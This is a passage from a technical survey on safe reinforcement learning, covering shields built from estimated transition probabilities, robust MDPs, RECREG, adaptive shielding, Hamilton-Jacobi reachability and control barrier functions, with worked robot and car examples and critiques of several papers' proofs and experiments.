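The experiments used four small environments, including a 15×19 *Pac-Man* maze with one ghost and more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The plots show only the reward. The paper relies on the proof to establish safety and does not compare the algorithm with other methods.

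### When the probabilities are wrong

All these calculations assume the transition probabilities are correct. Suppose each puddle really sends the robot into the pit with probability 0.2, but the probability in the model is 0.1. The budget shield still lets the robot cross both one avoidable puddle and the last one. The actual risk is then $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, although the shield was supposed to keep it below 0.2.

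Very small errors in the model's probabilities matter in long runs. If the true probability of an accident is 0.0002 per step but the model uses 0.0001, the risk over 1,000 steps is about 18% instead of the 9.5% calculated from the model.

Such errors are also harder to notice than a missing transition. When the water tank leaked, a single measurement contradicted the abstraction. But one fall into the pit, or even two in a row, does not contradict a model in which falls have a probability of 0.1. Only the frequency of falls over many crossings can show that the model is wrong, and each fall is a violation.

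*ProSh* (2025) applies budgets to expected cost without a known model, using a learned estimate of future cost. Its guarantee weakens as the estimate's error grows. If the error is at most $\Delta$, the agent can exceed its budget by up to $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $99\Delta$. If a designer can instead bound the transition probabilities, a program can compute budgets for the worst case within those bounds.

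## Learning unknown transition probabilities from samples

An engineer who does not know the transition probabilities can estimate them by counting. If the engineer drives the robot through a puddle 100 times and it falls into the pit 8 times, the estimated probability of a fall is 0.08. The simplest way to build a shield is to treat such estimates as exact and compute the risks from them. The robot's actual risk under this shield can exceed the limit even if the engineer collected the data correctly.

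### Why estimates make a shield too optimistic

Overestimates and underestimates of risk do not cancel out, because a shield looks for the action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose five routes lead to the charger, each sends the robot into the pit with probability 0.05, and the engineer tries each one 20 times. Any given route produces no falls in its 20 trials with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so there is an 89% chance that at least one of the five produces none. The shield then estimates that route's risk as zero and lets the robot use it without limit, although the true risk of a fall within three trips is 14%.

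More data reduces the errors in estimated transition probabilities, but no finite amount removes them. A safe shield therefore has to allow for how wrong the estimates could be.

### A confidence interval for one transition

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the frequency in $n$ independent trials, then

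$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ gives the number of trials needed for a margin of $t$ with confidence $1-\alpha$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

Suppose the robot falls with probability 0.01, and the designer wants to show with 95% confidence that this probability is below 0.05. The margin is $t = 0.04$, so $n = \ln 40 / 0.0032 \approx 1{,}150$ crossings. If the robot falls in 1% of them, the confidence interval extends to 0.05. The observed frequency could turn out slightly higher, so the designer needs more crossings to be fairly sure of success. Halving the margin requires four times as many crossings.

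Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of $p$, but its interval is wider than necessary for rare events, whose observed frequencies vary less. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which the probability of seeing no more falls than were observed is $\alpha/2$. After two falls in 200 crossings, the upper end is 0.036 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.106 with Hoeffding. Both methods assume independent trials with a constant probability of falling.

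A shield relies on many intervals at once. If there are $\psi$ transitions and each interval is wrong with probability at most $\tau$, the probability that any of them is wrong is at most $\psi\tau$. The designer can keep this bound at $\alpha$ by setting $\tau = \alpha/\psi$. A 15×15 grid with five actions, each leading to at most five possible cells, has up to 5,625 transitions. Covering all of them raises the number of samples needed for each combination of a cell and an action from about 1,150 to 3,850. The increase is this small because the number of samples depends only logarithmically on $\tau$. The grid has 1,125 such combinations, so the designer needs about 4.3 million samples in total.

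### Planning against an adversary

The intervals turn the MDP into a robust MDP, which has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions for each state and action instead of a single one. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat it as a game in which the agent chooses an action $a$ and an adversary then chooses any distribution $\mu$ from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. The adversary may choose differently each time the agent returns to a state. This is pessimistic, because the real environment's probabilities are fixed.

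The smallest risk the agent can be sure of is now the smallest solution of a robust Bellman equation:

$$\beta(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is violating} \\ \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take the patch of ice again, where the robot can creep or stride. Suppose the engineer knows which outcomes are possible and tries each action 100 times, and the frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are:

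| Action | Falls into the pit | Stays on the ice | Reaches the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep | 0.016 to 0.113 | 0.653 to 0.831 | 0.127 to 0.292 |
| Stride | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0 | 0.824 to 0.951 |

The adversary moves as much probability as it can to the worst outcome. If the robot strides, it falls with probability 0.176. If it creeps once and then strides, the adversary can raise the risk to $0.113 + 0.760 \times 0.176 \approx 0.247$. Striding has the lower worst-case risk, so $\beta(\text{ice}) = 0.176$, although the true value is 0.10. With a risk limit of 0.15, the program cannot build a shield from this data, even though a safe policy exists. After 1,000 strides with 100 falls, the upper end of the interval drops to 0.120, and the program can build the shield.

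The rule for splitting a violation budget changes in the same way. The budgets $q(s')$ that the agent assigns to the possible next states must now fit within its current budget $q$ whichever distribution the adversary chooses:

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,q(s') \le q$$

As before, no state may get a budget below $\beta(s')$, which is now the robust value.

In the example with three puddles, each puddle has a true risk of 0.1 and the risk limit is 0.2. Suppose the data shows only that the risk of each puddle is at most 0.12. Driving through the first puddle could then use up 0.12 of the allowed risk, leaving at most $0.08/0.88 \approx 0.091$ for the rest of the route. But the robot still has to cross the third puddle, which needs 0.12, so the shield makes it go around both of the others. With the exact probabilities, it could have crossed one of them. The shield can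 allow this only once the upper end of the interval falls below 0.1056, which takes roughly 11,000 crossings if the observed frequency is 0.1. The closer a policy's risk is to the limit, the more data the shield needs before it can allow that policy.

### What the robust shield guarantees

The soundness theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The designer has a finite safety abstraction, with the correct labels and a correct automaton for the specification.
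- The true transition probabilities of the abstraction lie in the sets $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$.
- The table of values for $\beta$ passes the same test as with known probabilities, but with the robust Bellman equation.
- The value of $\beta$ at the start is at most the risk limit.

Under these assumptions, every policy the shield accepts meets the risk limit in the real environment from the first training episode onwards. The agent also always has at least one acceptable choice.

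The assumption about the true probabilities holds only with confidence $1-\alpha$. If the assumption is false, the theorem gives no limit on the risk, and the error stays in the shield throughout training. With a risk limit of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.95, the overall probability of a violation in an episode could reach $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \approx 0.06$. A designer with a strict risk limit should therefore also choose a small $\alpha$, which requires relatively few extra samples.

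Counting also cannot rule out unobserved transitions, so the method needs either the transition graph or a known minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every existing transition. Assuming this minimum excludes transitions too rare to sample. With $p_{\min}$, the program can rule out further outcomes once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed ones add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$.

A second theorem shows that the shield does not reduce the agent's reward too much. It requires that $\beta$ at the start be strictly below the risk limit and that each history in the abstraction correspond to only one history in the full environment. The game *Pac-Man* meets the second condition because Pac-Man's path determines which coins he has collected. One of the paper's benchmarks does not meet it, because the agent fills a data buffer that empties at random and the shield ignores the buffer.

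For learned probabilities and rewards between $-Z$ and $Z$, the best policy under the shield falls short of the best safe policy by at most $\frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_T$, where

$$\epsilon_T = \epsilon_\beta + \gamma^T + \frac{T\eta + D}{\kappa + T\eta + D}$$

Here $\epsilon_\beta$ reflects numerical error in $\beta$, $\eta$ is the largest distance between a true distribution and any distribution in the learned set, and $D$ is the largest error in the minimal risk. The margin $\kappa$ is how far below the risk limit some policy stays even in the worst case. $T$ is a number of steps that can be chosen to minimize the bound. With enough data, $\eta$ and $D$ approach zero, and so does the loss from learning.

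For realistic amounts of data, the bound is not very informative. The factor $2Z/(1-\gamma)$ is already the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, no choice of $T$ brings $\epsilon_T$ below 0.99, even if $\epsilon_\beta$ and $D$ are zero. Reducing $\epsilon_T$ to 0.1 would require $\eta \approx 0.00001$, and hence billions of samples for each action in each state.

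### Robust shields against point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on two versions each of *Pac-Man*, a grid with bombs, and a data-streaming task. They compared these shields with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact and one that uses the true probabilities. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, and set the overall confidence to 0.95.

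With small and moderate samples, the shield built as if the estimates were exact often missed the required safety level, although agents using it often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever the program could build them. In a version of *Pac-Man* with slippery movement, small samples left the intervals too wide for any shield to meet the risk limit. With larger samples, the rewards approached those of the agent whose shield was built from the true probabilities.

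The tests are too small to confirm the stricter safety levels. Each result comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. One of the grid specifications requires a safety probability of 0.99, but even 45 episodes without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a violation is below 6.4%. The evidence that the robust shields are safe is therefore mainly the proof. The implementation divides any spare budget evenly among the next states instead of letting the agent choose, so it excludes some policies that the theory allows.

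### RECREG's limit for each step

Goodall and Belardinelli use a simpler rule in RECREG. They train a task policy to earn reward and, at the same time, a backup policy to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action at step $t$, the shield allows it if the risk of taking that action and following the backup policy from then on is below a limit $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise the agent takes the backup policy's action.

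The step limits must add up to at most ε. In an episode of $T$ steps, each limit can be $\varepsilon/T$. For infinite runs, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest $\epsilon_t = 6\varepsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$. With ε = 0.05, the limit starts at 0.03 and falls to 0.0003 by the tenth step.

With this rule, the agent does not have to assign budgets to next states, but the rule can be very strict because each step's limit has to cover all future risk. In the slippery corridor, a risk limit of 0.05 over 100 steps gives 0.0005 per step, so the shield never lets the robot onto the bomb, even though crossing carries a risk of only about 0.01. A less strict variant keeps a running budget and subtracts only the immediate risk of each action.

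According to the paper's theorem, the total risk stays within ε if the step limits add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. These conditions are not quite sufficient. Suppose ε is 0.05 and an episode has two steps, each with a limit of 0.025. At the first step, every action has a 0.04 risk of a violation, so the backup policy acts. At the second step, the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.024, and the shield allows it. The total risk is $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.024 \approx 0.063$, which exceeds ε. The proof omits the risk taken by the backup policy before the task policy acts. The total risk is at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the step limits, so a designer can restore the guarantee by keeping this bound within ε.

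RECREG's three modes differ in how the shield finds the risk of an action:

- In the exact mode, a program computes the safest backup policy and all the risks from the known transition probabilities before training.
- In the model-based mode, the program uses its estimated transition probabilities to compute the risk over the next $H$ steps. It allows an action only if the estimated risk is at most $\epsilon_t - \epsilon'$, where $\epsilon'$ is a margin for error.
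- In the model-free mode, the program keeps a separate table of risk estimates for each number of remaining steps. After each move, it adjusts the estimate towards 1 if there was a violation, and otherwise towards the estimate for the new state with one step fewer.

The last two modes look only $H$ steps ahead. They assume that if an action's risk of ever causing a violation is at least $\epsilon_t$, then its risk within $H$ steps is also at least $\epsilon_t$. For example, a car that can no longer stop in time will hit the obstacle soon. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that a designer who does not know $H$ can increase it until the agent reaches the required safety level, but checking this requires counting violations.

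### How many visits the guarantee needs

In the model-based mode, the guarantee holds with confidence $1-\alpha$ only after the agent has tried every action in every state about

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\alpha}$$

times, up to a constant factor, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Errors in the model add up over $H$ steps, so each distribution has to be accurate to within $\epsilon'/H$. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data, which explains the square. The factor $|S|$ is there because any state could follow any other.

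For a 15×15 grid with five actions, $H = 10$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and α = 0.05, the more precise formula in the proof gives about 330 million visits for each combination of a cell and an action, or 370 billion in total. If the designer knows that each action can lead to at most five cells, the same argument gives about 27 million visits per combination. But $\epsilon'$ has to be smaller than the step limit. Splitting a risk limit of 0.05 evenly over 100 steps would require $\epsilon' < 0.0005$, which takes more than 400 times as many visits. These are worst-case figures, and an agent may behave safely with far less data, but the theorem does not cover it until it has made the required number of visits.

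In small environments, Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with seven other methods, including several that limit expected cost. RECREG almost always reached the required safety level, with some exceptions in the larger environments, while the other methods were less consistent. The main results cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they do not show how many violations occurred while RECREG was collecting its data.

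They also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, the budget shield from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Both methods know the true probabilities:

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
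| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| *Pac-Man* | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

Each method fell short of the required safety in one environment, by no more than the reported margin of error. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, although in theory ProbShield allows every safe policy and RECREG does not. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger set of choices, which makes it harder for the agent to find a good policy.

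### Where the samples come from

Someone has to collect the data before any of these guarantees apply. If the robot falls with probability 0.01, 1,150 crossings include about 12 falls on average. On the ice, 20,000 strides include about 2,000. A robust shield cannot make this data collection safe. Before the first crossing, the interval for the probability of a fall runs from 0 to 1, so the shield blocks the crossing and no data is collected. RECREG's theorem similarly requires many visits to actions that a working shield would block.

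Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator, which can start in any state and where falls do no harm. Their abstraction of *Pac-Man* has 4,624 states, so 20,000 samples per state amount to about 92 million samples for each possible move. But the intervals are estimates of the simulator's transition probabilities. If the real ice is twice as slippery as the simulated ice, more samples only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The simulator is therefore the designer's prior knowledge about the transitions, and the intervals protect only against sampling error.

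Past logs can provide samples from the real environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method by Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen that computes a robust shield from a fixed data set. A log contains only what earlier drivers or controllers did. If they crossed a bridge three times without falling, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a fall still reaches 0.71, so a robust shield with a low risk limit will block the bridge. The agent stays safe but cannot find out whether the bridge is a good shortcut. The log is also useful only if the environment has not changed since it was collected, and someone else has already taken the risks of collecting it.

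### Learning under a provisional shield

Brorholt and colleagues have the agent collect its own data under a shield that improves as it learns. They assume that the designer knows the transition graph but not the probabilities, and that every episode begins in the initial state. After every 1,000 episodes, a program updates the probability estimates and computes a new shield.

The shield allows an action if the agent has at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows any action whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest. Like a δ-shield, it doesn't prevent small risks from adding up.

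A robust shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, which can stop the agent from learning because the shield treats untried actions like dangerous ones. An optimistic shield uses the best probabilities and allows almost everything at first. Brorholt and colleagues use a robust shield by default, but with probability 0.05 at each step, the agent bypasses it and picks a random action from the full set, including the blocked ones. When they limited these random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring after it found an allowed route.

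In a 100-step episode, the agent makes about five of these unshielded choices, so there is no guarantee during learning. The default intervals also come from a method without a confidence level. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality have one, but sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. Brorholt and colleagues aim for few violations rather than none. In most of their five environments, the agent had about as many violations during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities.

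The number of steps the shield looks ahead made a large difference in two environments. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In the other, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well. The table gives the reward and the share of unsafe episodes for the final policies, averaged over 100 training runs:

| Steps ahead | Roads: reward | Roads: unsafe | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe |
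|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Without a shield, 99.2% of episodes near the gravity well were unsafe. On the roads, the shield prevented accidents only when it looked far enough ahead, so the designer has to know how long danger can take to appear.

In a test where an aircraft must avoid another, the default shield led to a final policy that was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, and optimistic shields led to safer ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent's first route soon looks safer than the alternatives because the agent has more data about it. The robust shield then keeps the agent on that route, even if an untried one would be safer.

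### A guarantee from the first episode

Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, do not need samples because they assume that the designer already knows a bound on the transition probabilities. Their agent has to complete a task within each episode, such as picking up a package and delivering it, with at least a chosen probability. The time windows for parts of the task may stretch as long as the whole task fits into the episode. The method assumes the following:

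- For every state and action, the designer knows which next states are possible and which of them have a probability of at least $1-u$, for some chosen $u$. The exact probabilities can be unknown.
- No possible move increases the number of steps needed to complete the task by more than one.
- Every possible starting state is close enough to completing the task for the bound below to reach the required probability.

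The second assumption simplifies the formula, and Aksaray and colleagues note that a more conservative bound can replace it. But there must be some limit on how much one move can increase the distance, so the environment cannot contain pits with no exit. A robot that fell into one could never complete the task, which would make the distance infinite.

Suppose the agent needs $d$ more steps and has $k$ left. Each slip costs it at most two steps, one for the slip and one to make up the lost ground. It can therefore afford $\lfloor (k-d)/2 \rfloor$ slips, and if it heads straight for its goal, it succeeds with probability at least

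$$\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor (k-d)/2 \rfloor} \binom{k}{i} u^i (1-u)^{k-i}$$

The agent may explore with an action only if this bound would still meet the required probability after the worst possible outcome. Otherwise, it has to head for the goal. Suppose $u = 0.1$, the required probability is 0.7, and a robot is four steps from the charger. If it has eight steps left, the worst outcome of a move puts it five steps away with seven left. The bound is then 0.85, so the robot may explore. If it has seven steps left, the worst outcome puts it five steps away with six left. The bound is then 0.53, so the robot has to go straight to the charger.

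The theorem states that the agent completes the task with at least the required probability in every episode, but its proof has a gap similar to the one in RECREG. For example, a robot starts at one end of a corridor of nine cells and has ten steps to reach a charger at the other end. Each move has a 0.1 probability of going the wrong way, which leaves the robot in place if it is at the wall. The required probability is 0.7. All the assumptions hold, and the bound at the start is 0.74, but a robot that turns back whenever it is allowed to explore reaches the charger in time with probability 0.63. The rule lets the robot use up any lead it gains from lucky moves, so the lucky runs don't make up for the unlucky ones.

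In the paper's experiments, a simulated drone moved as intended with probability 0.9 and had to complete a delivery within 62 steps with probability at least 0.7. With $u = 0.1$, it succeeded in 85.3% of 400,000 episodes, while an agent that had to learn the same task from rewards succeeded in 35.8%. In another set of runs, raising $u$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the success rate from 83.9% to 99.0% but lowered the average reward from 194 to 131.

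Aksaray and colleagues did not test a value of $u$ that was too low. In the corridor, the bound at the start drops from 0.74 to 0.38 if moves actually fail with probability 0.2. Aksaray and colleagues suggest that the designer base $u$ on empirical data, which someone would have to collect before the first episode.

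## Reachable sets and verified monitors for physical systems

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list its states or count how often each one follows another. Engineers describe such a system with equations of motion and add a disturbance bound for everything the equations leave out, such as wind, worn brakes or a wet road. The equations and the bound replace the transition graph and determine which states can follow which, but not how probable each transition is.

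### Stopping in time

Suppose a car drives towards an obstacle at speed $v$. If its brakes slow it by at least $b$, measured in m/s², it stops within $v^2/2b$. A shield can keep the car safe by braking fully once the remaining distance has fallen to that value. At 10 m/s with $b = 5$, this is 10 m. The table shows what happens if the designer assumes 5 m/s² and the brakes are weaker:

| Actual braking | Distance needed to stop from 10 m/s | Speed at the obstacle if braking starts 10 m away |
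|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 0 |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 6.3 m/s |

The proof that the car stops in time is valid, but it assumes the car brakes at 5 m/s² or more. Assuming 3 m/s² instead gives a guarantee for all three cars, but the one with the best brakes then has to keep 6.7 m more distance than it needs. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, call this a fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis. Cautious bounds leave the agent little room to learn, while bounds that are too tight may void the guarantee.

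A real shield also cannot act at every instant. Suppose it decides once every $T$ seconds, and the car can accelerate at up to $A$. Before it allows full acceleration, the shield has to check that the car could still stop afterwards:

1. During the next period, the car travels $vT + AT^2/2$ and reaches the speed $v + AT$.
2. If it then brakes, it travels another $(v+AT)^2/2b$.

The distance to the obstacle must be at least the sum of the two, which is

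$$vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{AT^2}{2}+Tv\right)$$

The first term on the right is the stopping distance from before, and the second is the extra distance the car needs because it may have to wait for the shield's next decision before braking. At 10 m/s, with $b = 5$ and $A = 2$, the car needs 11.4 m if the shield decides every 0.1 seconds and 17.35 m if it decides every 0.5 seconds.

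Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use this condition for a train that has to stop before a given point on the track. The safety proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every allowed choice keeps true. Here the invariant is that the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance, $v^2/2b$. Braking keeps it true because the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the remaining distance. Accelerating keeps it true because the shield checks the condition first. The train therefore never passes the point, however long it runs.

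### Reachable sets

The forward reachable set contains every state the system can be in after a given time, for a given starting state and plan, under any disturbance within the bound. If the car brakes from 10 m/s at an unknown rate between 3 and 5 m/s², then after one second its speed is between 5 and 7 m/s and it has travelled between 7.5 and 8.5 m. The plan is safe if none of the reachable sets between now and standstill contains a collision.

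The backward reachable set instead starts from the failures and contains every state from which the disturbance can force one, whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the largest set in which a controller can always stay safe, the continuous counterpart of the winning region for the water tank. For a car whose braking may be as weak as 3 m/s², this safe set contains every combination of distance and speed $v$ in which the distance is at least $v^2/6$.

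### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For most systems nobody can write down the largest safe set as simply as that. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing it. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) describes it as a game between the control $u$ and the disturbance $d$, in which the state changes at the rate $f(x,u,d)$. The designer chooses a function $l(x)$ that is negative exactly in the failure states, such as the distance to the obstacle. The value $V(x)$ is the lowest level to which $l$ ever falls if the game starts in $x$, the control keeps it as high as possible and the disturbance pushes it as low as possible. It satisfies

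$$\min\Big\{\,l(x)-V(x),\;\; \max_u \min_d \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\} = 0$$

For the car, with speed $v$, distance $g$ to the obstacle and weakest possible braking $b_{\min}$, the solution is $V = g - v^2/2b_{\min}$. When the car brakes at rate $b'$, the distance changes at the rate $-v$ and the speed at the rate $-b'$, so $V$ changes at the rate $-v + v\,b'/b_{\min}$. This is zero when $b' = b_{\min}$, as the equation requires.

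The safe set consists of the states where $V$ is zero or more. While $V$ is positive, the learning agent may take any action. When $V$ reaches zero, the controller must take the action that achieves the maximum in the equation.

Computing $V$ takes a lot of time when a system has many state variables, because programs usually store $V$ on a grid. With 100 points for each dimension, a car described by its position and speed needs 10,000 values, but a system with six state variables needs a trillion. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly and use low-dimensional examples. They also point to work that splits a system into loosely connected parts.

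### Updating the disturbance bound in flight

An agent can use its own measurements to tighten a bound that is too cautious at first. *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models* (2017) describes a 2014 method by Akametalu and colleagues that estimates the unknown part of the dynamics from data and switches to a safe control law when necessary.

Fisac and colleagues extend this approach by treating the disturbance as an unknown function $d(x)$ of the state and bounding it at each state by a set $\hat{D}(x)$. They compute this set with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the disturbance at one state from measurements at others. $\hat{D}(x)$ usually shrinks where the robot has collected data, and the safe set grows when recomputed. The game covers the worst disturbance within $\hat{D}(x)$, but the claim that $\hat{D}(x)$ contains the true disturbance is only probabilistic.

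New data can also show that the bound is wrong. Fisac and colleagues therefore have the safe controller take over in two situations: when the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, and when recent measurements make the model look unreliable. They also calculate how long the model can be trusted after a good measurement. If the disturbance lies inside its bound by a margin $m$, it stays inside for at least

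$$\Delta t = \frac{m}{(L_d + L_{\hat{D}})\,C}$$

where $L_d$ and $L_{\hat{D}}$ limit how quickly the disturbance and its bound change from one state to another, and $C$ limits how fast the state changes. For a robot that moves at up to 10 m/s, with a margin of 0.2 and both limits at 0.05 per metre, this is 0.2 seconds. The limit $L_d$ on the true disturbance is again something that the designer has to know.

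In the experiment, a small four-rotor drone learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The safety analysis treated the drone as a point mass, and it never crashed while learning. The experimenters then switched on a fan, which changed the disturbance so that the earlier measurements no longer described it. When the drone's new measurements contradicted the model, it retreated from the affected region. Without the reliability check, a drone in the same situation can hit the ground even while following the safe control law, because that law relies on the outdated bound.

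*Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem* (2018) criticises the sharp division between the learner and the safe controller. The learner has no information about where the unsafe states are, so it may keep steering towards them. The abrupt changes of control can also have unexpected physical effects.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich works with forward reachable sets. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022), a program computes the reachable set as a function of the agent's action, using polynomial zonotopes, which are shapes described by polynomials. The requirement that the set not touch an obstacle then becomes a condition on the action. Among the actions that meet this condition, the program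 picks the one closest to the agent's proposal.

In the braking example, suppose the car is 16 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the shield decides every 0.5 seconds, and the agent wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². Accelerating until the next decision and then braking to a stop would take 17.35 m. A shield that can choose only between the agent's action and full braking therefore has to brake, while one that can correct the action reduces the acceleration to 0.87 m/s², for which 16 m is just enough.

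This calculation has to finish before the next action is due. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, compares it with checking a finished policy in advance for every possible state. For a self-driving car, the advance check would have to cover every traffic situation that could occur, and do so again after each change to the policy. Checking only the current state avoids this. But the correction by Kochdumper and colleagues involves an optimization problem with some whole-number variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. Feng and colleagues add that methods of this kind mostly guarantee safety only for a limited time ahead. The car avoids that limit because each check includes braking to a standstill.

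The model also has to cover other road users. According to Krasowski, engineers can often estimate a vehicle's dynamics from recorded drives, but they can't be certain what another driver will do next.

### Barrier functions for logical rules

A control barrier function is cheaper to use than a full reachability computation. It is a function $h(x)$ that is zero or more in a set of safe states, together with a rule for how quickly it may fall:

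$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number. If the rule always holds, then $h$ at time $t$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative. For a robot that can set its own velocity directly, $h$ could be its distance from a wall. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s when 2 m away, but only up to 0.5 m/s when 0.5 m away.

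The function $h$ has to suit the system. For the car, the value function $g - v^2/2b_{\min}$ works because full braking never lets it fall. The distance to the obstacle does not work, because the car cannot change its speed instantly. Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part. Once the designer has one, the shield only needs to find the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality. For many systems the inequality is linear in the action, so a computer can do this very quickly.

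*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) derives the barrier functions from a temporal logic formula. The formula is translated into an automaton in which a violation leads to a trap state, like $q_3$ in the rule about the bomb. Each transition into a trap state has a condition, such as "the robot is in region 3", written as an inequality on the system's state. Negating that inequality gives the barrier function, which in this example is the distance to the edge of region 3. When the automaton changes state, the set of barrier functions also changes.

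In their test, a simulated robot has to visit region 1 or region 2 before region 3. Until it reaches region 3, it must stay in a channel of points $(x, y)$ with $|y - x| < w$. The two walls give the barrier functions $w - (y-x)$ and $w + (y-x)$. With these functions, the robot never left the channel during learning. Without them, it left often at first, then less often because it received a penalty each time.

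Two obstacles also move near the channel. Li and Belta's program has exact equations for the robot but none for the obstacles, so no barrier function covers them and the formal guarantee doesn't extend to them. During training the robot may collide with them, and it learns from the reward to keep its distance.

The barrier can also block progress. In one run, a simple controller headed for the nearest region, which lay outside the channel, and the barrier held the robot at the wall. The learning agent found that it would get stuck there and went to the other region.

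### Deadlines and moving targets

"Reach the charger within 60 seconds" does not describe a fixed region to stay in, since where the robot may be depends on how much time remains. Yüksel and colleagues use a barrier function that measures spare time. If $\tau$ is the time left and $D$ the distance to the charger, then

$$h = \tau - \frac{D + w_{\max}\,\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the highest speed of the charger, $u_{\max}$ that of the robot, and $d_{\max}$ the strongest disturbance. The fraction is the time that the robot needs if the charger flees and the disturbance always pushes the wrong way. Suppose the robot can move at 2 m/s, the wind can push it at 0.5 m/s and the charger can drive at 0.5 m/s. With the charger 30 m away and 60 seconds left, the worst case takes 40 seconds, which leaves 20 to spare. If both stay where they are, the spare time runs out when 30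 seconds are left, and the robot has to go.

When the robot has several tasks, a program first looks for an order in which it can complete all of them even in the worst case. The program then applies the same calculation to each task in that order and enforces the tightest resulting constraint. Yüksel and colleagues describe the learning as model-free, but the guarantee depends on the form of the equations and on all three speed limits.

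Two simulations used episodes of 300 steps. In the first, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it satisfied this rule in 99.56% of training. In the second, it also had to reach two randomly moving targets in given time windows and stay at each for ten steps, and it satisfied all the requirements in 95.2% of training.

In most of the failures, the robot arrived late. When its top speed is too low to satisfy the inequality, the program relaxes the inequality by an amount $\epsilon$, and a theorem limits the delay to $\epsilon/\gamma$ steps, where $\gamma$ corresponds to $\alpha$ above. Because the optimization determines $\epsilon$, the designer does not know in advance how long the delay can be.

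### A rule about how to avoid a collision

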